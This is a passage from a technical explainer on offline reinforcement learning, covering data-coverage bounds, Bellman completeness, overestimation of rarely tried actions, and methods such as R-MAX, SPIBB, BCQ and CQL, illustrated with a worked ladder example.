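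This ratio has a convenient upper bound for linear functions, which describe each pair by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and predict a weighted sum of them. If the Bellman errors are also weighted sums of the features, the ratio is at most

$$\max_u \frac{u^\top \Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top \Sigma_D u}$$

where $\Sigma_\pi$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the target policy, $\Sigma_D$ is the same average under the data, and $u$ ranges over all directions in feature space. The data have to vary in every feature direction that the target policy uses, but they need not contain the same states.

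If the Bellman errors on the ladder had to lie on a straight line when plotted against the rung number, a constant and the rung number would be enough features to represent them. Ignoring the choice of action, the coefficient would then fall from 6.2 million to about 117, and $\sqrt{C/n}$ from 21 to 0.09. An even weaker condition requires only that the data cover the target policy's average feature vector, which lowers the coefficient to about 83. This condition guarantees an accurate overall return, but not accurate values at individual states.

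A small coefficient based on features is only as reliable as the features, and the result here depends almost entirely on the straight-line assumption. We cannot use the recordings to test that assumption above rung 7, and it is false for this ladder because the prize probability on rung 15 can be any number between 0 and 1.

Another refinement keeps the raw ratios but stops the worst pair from dominating the bound. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studied learned models that predict what an environment will do next. The ratios apply to complete histories followed by an action, not to states. For any threshold $c \ge 1$, call such a pair poorly covered if the target policy reaches it more than $c$ times as often as the recording policy does. For returns between 0 and 1, the value error is at most

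$$\delta_\pi(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

Here $\delta_\pi(c)$ is the probability that a run of the target policy enters a poorly covered pair at least once. The quantity $\eta$ is the learned model's average extra prediction loss compared with an ideal predictor, in bits per run of the recording policy.

The proof uses a hybrid model that follows the ideal predictor until the first poorly covered pair and the learned model from then on. The hybrid differs from the ideal predictor only in runs that enter such a pair, which gives the first term. It differs from the learned model only on well-covered pairs, where the loss can grow by at most a factor of $c$, and this gives the second term.

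Suppose the ladder's recording policy always lets go on rung 7, while a new target policy climbs with probability 0.5 on every rung. The ratio for climbing from rung 7 is infinite, so the bound based on $C$ is useless. But the target policy makes that climb in only 0.4 per cent of runs, and every pair it visits before then has a ratio of at most 36. If the extra loss is 0.0001 bits per run, the value error is at most $0.004 + 0.035 = 0.039$. The always-climbing policy makes that climb with probability 1, so this bound is useless for it too.

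The result is hard to apply directly because $\delta_\pi(c)$ depends on the environment, and Suwandi does not claim that an arbitrary finite dataset can supply it. The extra loss is also an average over all possible runs, so a low training loss doesn't establish it.

### Unknown successors and untried actions

Bootstrapping spreads an extrapolation error, such as a wrong prediction for the unvisited rung 8, to the well-visited rungs below. More visits to those rungs don't correct the error. If a thousand times as many runs passed through rungs 0 to 7 without going higher, the constant estimates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would still fit the climbs equally well.

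Actions missing from the data cause a similar problem within a single state. In an example by Suwandi, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and a second action gives the same reward with probability 0.9. The recording policy always chooses the safe action. The learned model predicts the safe action perfectly but gives the second one a success probability of 0.1. Its extra prediction loss on the recording policy's runs is zero, however many there are. A planner using this model also chooses the safe action, and on average gets 0.4 less reward per run than it would from the second action. Because the planner never tries the second action, further runs don't expose the mistake.

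### Bellman completeness and divergence

Even when the data cover every state and action, the bound holds only if the candidate functions satisfy a further condition. This is because the Bellman error is hard to measure when each record contains only one successor state. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a state leads to a successor worth 0 or one worth 1. Without rewards or discounting, the first state is worth 0.5, yet this correct estimate differs by 0.5 from the value of either successor. Simply minimising the squared differences would therefore favour functions that give the two successors similar values, even if those values are wrong.

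Jiang and Xie describe a correction in which a second function learns to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the successor. Its remaining squared error measures the noise, which the algorithm then subtracts. In their basic version, both functions come from the same class $\mathcal F$, which must be *Bellman complete*. For every function $f$ in the class, the function

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big]$$

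must also belong to it. Containing the true value function is not enough.

Without completeness, value iteration can diverge. Each round of this method computes a target for every record, equal to the reward plus the discounted current value estimate of the successor state, and then fits a new function to these targets. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that the estimates can grow without limit even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter linear function class that contains the true values.

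A system with two states, A and B, shows how. A leads to B, B leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The class contains the functions that assign $\theta$ to A and $2\theta$ to B, and $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. From a current parameter $\theta$, both states get the target $2\gamma\theta$. If the data contain A and B equally often, the next parameter $\theta'$ minimises

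$$(\theta' - 2\gamma\theta)^2 + (2\theta' - 2\gamma\theta)^2$$

and the solution is $\theta' = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma\theta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each round multiplies the estimate by 1.188. After 50 rounds it is about 5,500 times as large as at the start, although both states have unlimited visits and no successor is missing.

The class cannot represent equal, non-zero values for A and B, so every fit is a compromise that raises the value of B too far. If the records came from one long run of the system, almost all of them would be of B, and each round would multiply the estimate by 0.99, so the estimate would converge even with the same class.

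Making the class larger does not always help. In this example, the class containing only the zero function is complete, the larger one-parameter class is not, and a still larger class with a separate value for each state is complete again. This rarely happens in ordinary prediction problems, where a richer class can usually only improve the best available fit, given enough data.

### Exponential lower bounds

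Unlike divergence, which is a failure of one method, lower bounds apply to every algorithm. For linear classes, Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even if the true values are weighted sums of known features and the data cover every feature direction well. The small coefficient that feature coverage gave on the ladder therefore does not guarantee a reliable estimate by itself.

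Errors in value estimates can grow by a constant factor with every step back from the end of a run. If the factor is 2, an error of one in a million grows to about 1 after twenty steps. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so bringing the initial error below one in a million takes about a trillion records.

A bounded concentrability coefficient $C$ does not guarantee accurate estimation from a feasible amount of data, even when the function class contains the true value function. Foster and colleagues proved this for general classes in 2021, as Jiang and Xie recount. An algorithm needs some further structure, such as completeness.

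Bins provide such structure. If each function is constant within each bin, fitting averages the targets in that bin, and averaging never increases the largest difference between two functions. Value iteration then converges, and the function class only has to contain the true values. However, the coverage condition is less natural, because the data must cover the states that the target policy would visit in an artificial system that treats all state-action pairs in a bin as interchangeable.

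Xie and Jiang used this idea in 2021 to choose between two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. They group state-action pairs together when each candidate predicts nearly the same value for all of them. With values between 0 and 1 and steps of 0.1, this creates about 100 groups, however many states there are. The same kind of coverage condition applies.

### The inventory experiment

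The inventory experiment in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* shows the effect of coverage on value estimates. A shop stocks up to 15 units of each of two products and can order up to 10 of one and 8 of the other each period, so the random recording policy has 99 possible orders to choose from. Demand is random, and there are costs for ordering, storage and lost sales. The algorithm learned from a single trajectory, which had 30,000 steps in the main experiment, and used a Gaussian kernel to spread each observation over similar states and orders.

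The benchmark was a numerical solution on a grid of 625 stock levels, or 61,875 combinations of stock level and order, so the trajectory contained fewer than one record for every two combinations. The paper scales rewards to lie roughly between $-1$ and 0 and sets $\gamma = 0.7$, which gives values a range of about 3.3. The overestimate of 0.1 under full coverage was only about 3 per cent of that range, because sharing information between neighbours made up for the low counts.

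More data would not necessarily remove the remaining error. The paper proves that the estimates converge, but to a smoothed version of the true values. Its bound on the smoothing error is proportional to the ratio of the highest to the lowest density of recorded pairs. An unvisited region has zero density, which makes the bound infinite.

In the second setting, the typical demand rose from 5 and 4 units to 8 and 7, while the random orders still averaged 5 and 4. Stock rarely built up, so the trajectory stayed in the corner where both stock levels were low. The evidence that the estimates failed at high stock levels is a visual comparison of plots from one setting, without error figures, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy fell with distance from that corner.

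Some policies could reach the high stock levels. A shop that ordered the maximum in each period would add an average of 2 units of one product and 1 of the other per period, and would soon enter the region where the learned values were wrong.

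## Acting on value estimates in sparsely visited regions

Learning algorithms use value estimates to choose actions, and the choice adds another error. Hoeffding's bound applies to an average picked in advance, but an algorithm that takes the highest of several averages tends to pick one that is too high by chance.

Suppose a state has ten actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the recordings contain four trials of each. Each action's average reward is an unbiased estimate of its true value, 0.5, but there is a 48 per cent chance that at least one action was rewarded in all four trials. The expected value of the highest of the ten averages is about 0.86. With 100 trials of each action, it is about 0.58. When the number of trials per action, $n$, is large, the highest average exceeds the true value by an expected $0.77/\sqrt{n}$, approximately.

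The problem is worse when some actions have been tried far more often than others. Suppose one action has a true value of 0.6 and thousands of trials, while the other nine are worth 0.5 and have four trials each. Any of the nine that succeeded at least three times will look better than the best action, and there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one did. So even in a frequently visited state, the choice can depend on the actions tried least.

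### How the excess reaches earlier states

To find a better policy than the recorded one, algorithms such as Q-learning bootstrap from the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

which uses the highest estimate at the next state $s'$. Bootstrapping passes any excess in that estimate back to earlier states, as it does other errors.

On the ladder, climbing carries no penalty and there is no discounting, so the estimated value of rung 0 under the best policy is the highest average prize on any rung with data. This assumes that the algorithm ignores the untried climb from rung 7. Suppose every $p_k$ is 0.5 and the number of times runs let go falls from 7,000 on rung 0 to five on rung 6 and two on rung 7. The estimate for rung 0 then averages about 0.73, even though the average prize over the 7,000 trials on rung 0 is very close to 0.5. In more than half of such datasets, the highest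 average comes from rung 6 or 7.

If the actions in later states also have noisy value estimates, the overestimates add up. If an endless series of new states each offers ten actions that give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each action has been tried four times, the true value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 5, but the estimate averages 8.6.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, found this kind of failure on a five-by-five grid where a quarter of all moves went in the wrong direction. Their plain learner built a model from the observed frequencies and computed the best policy in that model. The learned policies beat the policy that recorded the data on average, but some were disastrous, even when learned from very large datasets. They attribute these failures to actions that the recording policy seldom took, some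 of which appeared only once or twice in the data. When they collected the data with uniformly random actions instead, the plain learner became safe at 100 trajectories. This supports their explanation, although random actions also change which states the data contain.

### E3 and R-MAX

If the learner can collect more data, it can try rare actions until their estimates are reliable. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced one such algorithm, E3, which treats a state as known after a set number of visits. E3 explores while there is an efficient way to learn more, and otherwise follows the best policy in its learned model. Earlier guarantees for general Markov decision processes held only in the limit of infinitely many visits. Kearns and Singh proved that E3 reaches near-optimal performance in a number of steps polynomial in the number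 of states, the required accuracy and the time scale of the problem.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, removed the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Their algorithm keeps a count for each state-action pair and works as follows:

1. Start with a model in which every action earns the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and leads to an imaginary state that pays $R_{\max}$ forever.
2. Compute the best policy for the next $T$ steps in this model and follow it.
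3. Record each reward and next state. Once a pair has $m$ records, mark it as known and replace its imaginary outcome with the observed reward and transition frequencies.
4. Compute a new policy and continue.

Within $T$ steps, the policy either has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown pair or almost certainly stays among known ones. Reaching an unknown pair adds a record, and the algorithm needs only a finite number of records. If the policy stays among known pairs, the model predicts its reward accurately. No other policy can then be much better, because the model overestimates the value of unknown pairs.

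The proof sets $m$ to one more than the larger of a logarithmic term and $(4|S|TR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the accuracy. For 16 states, $T = 16$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about a trillion visits per pair. The proof shows that this many visits are enough, but fewer might also be. With $m = 100$ on the ladder, R-MAX would try every ending 100 times within 1,600 runs, including the one on rung 15, whereas the recording policy made 10,000 runs without reaching rung 8.

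This kind of learning requires the learner to be able to revisit states. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of a state where every action but one leads to very low value. A learner without prior knowledge has to try the bad actions to find this out, and it can use what it learns only if it can return. They consider their results mainly interesting for systems in which every state is reachable from every other. Kearns and Singh note that the effect of early losses on a long-run average shrinks over time, but their effect on a discounted total does not. Their guarantee for discounted rewards therefore covers only the policy's future performance from the state where learning stops.

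R-MAX tries every unknown action that it can reach, however poor its prospects. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, instead add a bonus to each action's expected value, equal to the expected gain from learning the action's true value. For an action other than the current favourite, the gain is the amount by which its true value exceeds the favourite's estimate, or zero if it does not. Suppose the favourite is known to be worth 0.55 and a new action is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The new action's expected value is 0.5 and its bonus is 0.10, so the learner tries it. If the favourite were worth 0.6, the bonus would be 0.08 and the learner would not try the new action. The bonus shrinks towards zero as the estimates become certain.

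### Copying the recording policy

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot test a promising but rare action before the policy goes into use. Laroche and colleagues therefore developed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which falls back on the policy that recorded the data wherever records are few. "Bootstrapping" here means this fallback, not learning one estimate from another. The method needs the recording policy's action probabilities as well as its runs.

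SPIBB first estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the data and lists all state-action pairs with fewer than $m$ records. In each state, the new policy gives every listed action the probability it had under the recording policy, and gives the remaining probability to the unlisted action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm then recalculates the values of this policy in the estimated model and updates the policy again, repeating both steps until the policy stops changing.

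With $m = 100$ on the ladder, both actions have enough records on rungs 0 to 2, so the policy can change freely there. Rung 3 has about 189 records of letting go but only 81 of climbing. Climbing therefore keeps its probability of 0.3, and letting go keeps the other 0.7. From rung 3 upwards the new policy is identical to the recording policy, so the two have the same value at rung 3. The dataset has about 270 returns for estimating that value, so a lucky pair of prizes on rung 7 barely affects the estimate.

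### How many visits the guarantee needs

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true expected return is no more than $\zeta$ below the recording policy's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and $\hat J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi_b)$ are the returns of the new and recording policies in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in that model. The expression in brackets is the predicted improvement, and if it exceeds the first term, the bound guarantees a real improvement.

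Take a system of the ladder's size, with 16 states and two actions, and let $\gamma = 0.9$, since the bound is infinite without discounting. Let $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Keeping the first term to 0.1 requires

$$m = \frac{32}{0.1^2 \times 0.1^2}\,\ln\frac{2 \times 16 \times 2 \times 2^{16}}{0.05} \approx 320{,}000 \times 18.24 \approx 5.8 \text{ million}$$

visits to every pair where the policy may change. The most common pair in the ladder data, letting go on rung 0, has 7,000. With this threshold SPIBB would copy the recording policy everywhere.

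By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 returns are enough to estimate one average to within 0.1, which is about 32,000 times fewer. A factor of 100 in this difference comes from the discount, because a small error in the transition probabilities can affect many later steps. Covering every pair and every possible set of next states at once adds a factor of about 5. The remaining factor of 64 comes from a wider range of returns and from constants in the proof. The cut-off between frequently and sparsely visited states therefore depends on the claim it is used to support, and 100 visits is far too few for this claim.

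### Thresholds in the experiments

Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20. In the 16-state case, a threshold of 20 makes the first term about 54, but two returns between $-1$ and 1 can differ by at most 2. The formal guarantee therefore rules nothing out at these settings, and the evidence for safety is experimental.

That evidence is fairly good for small problems. On the grid, they judged safety by the average of the worst 1 per cent of results. By this measure, SPIBB performed at least as well as the recording policy, apart from slight failures at low thresholds with datasets of ten trajectories. They also tested randomly generated systems with 50 states and four actions, where SPIBB was the only method whose worst results remained safe when the recording policy was already close to optimal.

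"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) includes a test on a simulated helicopter task with continuous states, where a sum of similarities to recorded states replaced exact counts. An ordinary deep Q-network trained on the same data performed much worse than the recording policy. SPIBB improved the average result at count thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10 per cent of results at thresholds of 8 or more. This was only one task, and straight-line distance between its states was a sensible measure of similarity.

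A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. This lets it drop a rare action that looks bad, but it loses the formal guarantee. On the grid, it was still safer and performed better than the original. Laroche and colleagues suggest that it benefits because a reasonable recording policy tends to choose better-than-average actions. With uniformly random data, the original method did slightly better.

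### Reducing the requirement

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightened the bound without changing the algorithm. The factor $2^{|S|}$ arises because an action might lead to any subset of the states. The proof takes each action that has several possible next states and replaces it with a chain of two-way choices: the system moves to the first state or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, it faces the same choice for the second state, and so on. This replaces $2|S||A|2^{|S|}$ in the logarithm with $8|S|^2|A|^2$. A further version treats each two-way choice as a biased coin and calculates the uncertainty from a beta distribution, the standard description of what a series of tosses reveals about a coin's bias.

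| Method of calculation | 16 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ | 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB bound | 5.8 million | 100 million |
| Two-way choices | 3.8 million | 21 million |
| Two-way choices with beta distribution | 2.6 million | 16 million |

The numbers are visits per pair for a tolerance of 0.1. The original requirement grows in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with its logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues say that two-way choices reduce the required visits by a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but their formulas give 4.8. They also say that the new requirements are still infeasible in practice, so their experiments started from hand-picked thresholds and lowered them to the values the new bounds allow for the same $\zeta$. On the grid, the beta version began to improve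 on the recording policy with about half as much data.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, raised the counts without changing the threshold. If an engineer knows that a robot slips with the same probability in every square of a grid, records from all the squares can count towards one estimate. They also removed actions whose best case was worse than another action's worst case. On some test problems, these methods reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100.

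The experiments used thresholds of 200 and 1,000, so the guarantees were loose. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the permitted loss was about 41 at a threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000. Pooling also has a risk, because one wrong estimate affects many pairs. The worst runs with pooling fell further below the recording policy than the worst runs with ordinary SPIBB, though a higher threshold reduced the effect. Engineers also need to know beforehand which pairs share a probability, and they cannot confirm this from a handful of records.

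In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023) extended SPIBB to systems whose full state the controller cannot observe. They count combinations of the current observation and a limited memory of the past, assuming that this memory is enough.

### Limited changes and count-based penalties

A hard threshold treats 99 visits like one visit and 101 like a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give each state a budget $\epsilon$ for changing the policy:

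$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon, \qquad e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of the pair. Changing the probability of an action with 25 records costs twice as much as changing that of one with 100. If the new policy also looks at least as good as the old one in every state of the estimated model, judged by the old policy's values, its true value is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ lower, with probability $1-\delta$.

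In the 16-state case, a tolerance of 0.1 gives $\epsilon = 0.01$. With the ladder's counts, the probability of climbing could then rise by 9 percentage points on rung 0 and by 0.8 on rung 4. The 10,000 runs support these small changes, whereas SPIBB with the same tolerance allows none. A second theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues drops the condition on the new policy's form but relies on another assumption that, according to Wienhöft and colleagues, rarely holds.

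Another approach lowers the value estimates themselves. A *count-based penalty* replaces each estimate with

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

and chooses the action with the highest result. For returns between 0 and 1, $c = 1.36$ gives the lower end of the 95 per cent Hoeffding interval. In the earlier example with nine rare actions, four trials give a penalty of 0.68, so even a perfect record scores only 0.32. The well-tried action worth 0.6 scores about 0.59 with 10,000 trials, and the learner correctly chooses it.

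The learner also passes over good actions that have rarely been tried. Against that same alternative, an action with an average of 0.9 needs 19 trials before the learner will choose it, and one with an average of 0.65 needs about 460. Without new data, the learner will keep passing over any action that has had too few trials.

The constant $c$ is also hard to set. Laroche and colleagues tested a method called RaMDP, which penalises actions with few records. On the grid, it did very well on average when its penalty constant was 0.003. At 0.002 or less, it behaved like the plain learner. At 0.004 or more, it produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. Even at 0.003, some small datasets led to disastrous policies. On the helicopter task, none of the constants they tried between 0.001 and 0.1 worked.

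### When optimism or pessimism is justified

R-MAX overrates rarely tried actions, while SPIBB and count-based penalties are pessimistic about them. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether the learner will find out about it. Suppose every ending on the ladder gives a prize with probability 0.5, except that $p_{15}$ is unknown. Over the next 10,000 runs, a policy that stays within the recorded rungs wins about 5,000 prizes. R-MAX with $m = 100$ uses 1,600 runs for trials and then takes the best ending. It wins about 8,400 prizes if $p_{15}$ is 0.9, which is 3,400 more than the first policy, and about 4,950 if $p_{15}$ is 0, which is 50 fewer.

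If the climber were injured whenever it let go from rung 8 or higher without winning a prize, the trials on rungs 8 to 14 alone would cause about 350 injuries. Optimism suits simulators and other settings where failures do little harm and the learner can start again. An optimistic learner also corrects its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overrates. A pessimistic learner may never correct its underestimates, but pessimism is safer when the data are fixed or a failure is irreversible.

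Pessimism also works well only when the recording policy is good enough to copy. In the random systems, Laroche and colleagues found that SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets when the recording policy was poor. The plain learner and RaMDP did better in those cases, on average and in their worst results.

When engineers can collect data in several rounds, the original SPIBB method still allows some exploration, because it keeps taking rare actions at their recorded rates. If the first round of data on the ladder favours climbing, the new policy always climbs on rungs 0 to 2 and reaches rung 3 in every run. The next 10,000 runs would contain about 3,000 climbs from rung 3, 900 from rung 4 and 270 from rung 5, all above the threshold of 100. The variant that can drop rare actions might stop climbing at rung 3 after a few unlucky results, and later rounds would then add no data from the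 rungs above.

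## What a value network predicts in unvisited regions

A table of values has one entry for each state-action pair, and training changes an entry only if the data contain that pair. No run on the ladder climbed from rung 7, so the entry for that climb keeps its initial value. The programmer can find such entries by looking for pairs with a visit count of zero. A neural network computes a value from the coordinates of any state and action instead of storing separate entries, and its output for a pair absent from the data looks like any other output.

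A value network's prediction for an unvisited state depends on the network's architecture, which limits the functions it can fit, and on its random starting weights. It also depends on training data from distant states, because the network uses the same weights for every state.

In the ladder example, the precision of a prediction for a higher rung depends heavily on the type of curve fitted. Suppose every rung gives a prize with probability 0.5, and an engineer fits a curve of prize probability against rung number to the 10,000 recorded endings. A straight line and a parabola both fit the lower rungs closely. On rung 15, the line's prediction has a standard error of about 0.09, while the parabola's is about 0.8, too large to be useful for a probability. The line's smaller standard error is meaningful only if the true probabilities lie on a line.

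Networks with many inputs can extrapolate more predictably. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is often close to the best single guess for all the training data, which for squared error is the average target. The pattern held across eight datasets, several loss functions and two kinds of architecture. A value network that behaved this way would have small errors where true values are near the average, but it would overrate a state in which the drone is about to crash. With bootstrapping, the average target changes during training, so the constant would change too.

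### How one wrong prediction spreads

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the name *extrapolation error* to unrealistic value estimates for unseen state-action pairs. The error spreads as follows:

1. The data contain a step from $s$ to $s'$. To compute the target for that step, the algorithm needs the value of the action $a'$ that the current policy would take in $s'$, but no record shows $a'$ in that state.
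2. The network returns a number anyway, and it happens to be too high.
3. The target for the recorded step rises, and the policy shifts further towards $a'$ because its estimate is high.
4. The next update uses the same estimate again. The dataset is fixed, so no record of what $a'$ leads to ever corrects it.

As with rarely tried actions, choosing the highest estimate turns errors in both directions into an upward bias.

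If a network predicts 0.9 for climbing from rung 7 and every true prize probability is 0.5, Q-learning passes 0.9 down to rung 0, and the learned policy climbs all the way. Shared weights can make the overestimate grow. Suppose the network's estimate for climbing from rung 7 is always 10 per cent above its estimate for climbing from rung 6. Each update copies the higher estimate to rung 6, which raises both by 10 per cent. After 50 rounds, an estimate of 0.5 has grown to about 59, although no return on the ladder can exceed 1.

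Overestimation can even be useful to an online learner, which tries the overestimated actions and corrects its estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error leads the policy to collect data where the estimates are uncertain.

### The experiments that exposed the error

In 2019, many researchers described deep Q-learning methods as "off-policy", meaning that they could learn from data recorded by any policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A new DDPG learner trained on each of three datasets without acting in the simulator:

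- The first contained everything a DDPG agent did during a million training steps, with large random changes to its actions for variety.
- The second came from an agent that trained at the same time as the new learner, with smaller random changes. Both learned from the same growing set of records.
- The third contained a million steps by an agent that had already learned the task.

The new learner did much worse than the recording agent on all three datasets. With the shared data, it did much worse in every trial, even though both agents trained on the same data with the same algorithm. With the expert data, it soon switched to actions the expert never took and failed to learn the task. The new learner's value estimates were unstable or diverged on every dataset, while those of the agent that recorded the shared data stayed stable. The paper plots value estimates against measured returns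 but doesn't report the average difference between them.

Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes of error in a value network's predictions. First, state-action pairs may be absent from the data. Second, in a system with chance outcomes, a finite dataset gives the wrong transition frequencies. Third, training gives most weight to the pairs that are common in the data, so the fit can be poor for pairs the new policy prefers, even if some records contain them.

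The test used one algorithm without safeguards, but Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney found the same failure much more widely in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They paired an active learner, which played Atari video games, with a passive learner that trained on the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive learner generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of recorded states on average.

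Their results also weaken the explanation based on overestimation. The passive learner strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games. In a follow-up on four games, the passive learner used the active learner's value estimates to compute its targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is wrong generalisation to actions that are rare in the data, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem.

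Another version of the experiment copied a trained network, froze the original and used it to generate all the data. The copy started with a good policy and trained on records of that policy, yet its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Giving the copy a larger store of past records slowed its decline but mostly did not prevent it.

A small example by Fujimoto and colleagues shows how correct values can still lead to bad choices. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns 1 and leads to $s_1$. In $s_1$, action $a_0$ earns nothing and leads back to $s_0$. The dataset contains only these two steps, which are the best choices in their states. Because each action has only one record, a kernel method gives it the same value in both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these values are 5.26 for $a_1$ and 4.74 for $a_0$, and both are correct for the recorded state-action pairs. The policy therefore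 chooses $a_1$ in both states, although that action earns nothing in $s_1$.

### Restricting the policy to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). With a table of values, it takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset $D$ contains for the next state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in D} \hat Q(s',a')$$

On rung 7, the only option left is to let go. If the system is deterministic and the data consist of whole trajectories, the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that generated the data from any recorded state. If outcomes involve chance, there is still selection bias among rarely recorded actions.

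When actions are continuous, exact matches are too rare to use. The deep version of BCQ therefore trains a generator $G$ to produce actions like those recorded in similar states. The policy draws $n$ candidates and chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi_i}\ \hat Q(s,\, a_i + \xi_i), \qquad a_i \sim G(s), \quad |\xi_i| \le \Phi$$

where $\xi_i$ is a small learned adjustment. With one candidate and $\Phi = 0$, the policy imitates the data. With many candidates and a large $\Phi$, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. On expert data, a larger $\Phi$ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

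BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the policy that recorded the data on every task, though plain imitation did better on the expert data. In one task, BCQ clearly outperformed an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and had noise added to its other actions, using 100,000 steps recorded from that expert.

The method relies on its generator, which can produce actions unlike those in the data. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, also criticise this family of methods because the bounds grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, a factor of 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. They train the generator to separate recorded actions from artificial ones at right angles to them, which assumes that the artificial actions are unlike any in the data.

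### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free to choose any action but changes how the value network learns. Kim and Oh write its objective as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(\hat Q(s,a) - \mathcal T^\pi \hat Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\ a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The first term fits the usual bootstrapped targets. The second lowers the values of actions that the new policy $\pi$ prefers and raises those of recorded actions. For a table of values with the targets held fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

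$$\hat Q(s,a) = \mathcal T^\pi \hat Q(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the recording policy. The penalty grows as the new policy takes an action more often than the recording policy did. If the recording policy never took an action that $\pi$ uses, the objective has no minimum and training pushes the value down without limit. In a network, the shared weights restrain the fall, so architecture again affects the result.

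The penalty depends on the ratio of probabilities, not on the number of visits. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a target policy that always climbs, each climb incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times (1/0.3 - 1) \approx 0.23$, whether the rung has 10,000 visits or seven. From rung 0 to rung 7, the penalties add up to 1.63, more than the largest possible prize.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value if the policy changes slowly between updates, but the estimate can still be far too low. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. Less expert data would hurt most learners, so this result doesn't show that CQL's penalty was the cause. However, random data make each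 expert action rarer relative to the others, which increases the penalty on it. Kim and Oh's remedy is to compute targets from longer stretches of the recorded trajectories. This moves the estimates towards the recording policy's values, so a milder penalty is enough.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the question of what unseen actions are worth. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced it as a way to estimate the best recorded action's value without evaluating any other action. It trains two value functions by minimising

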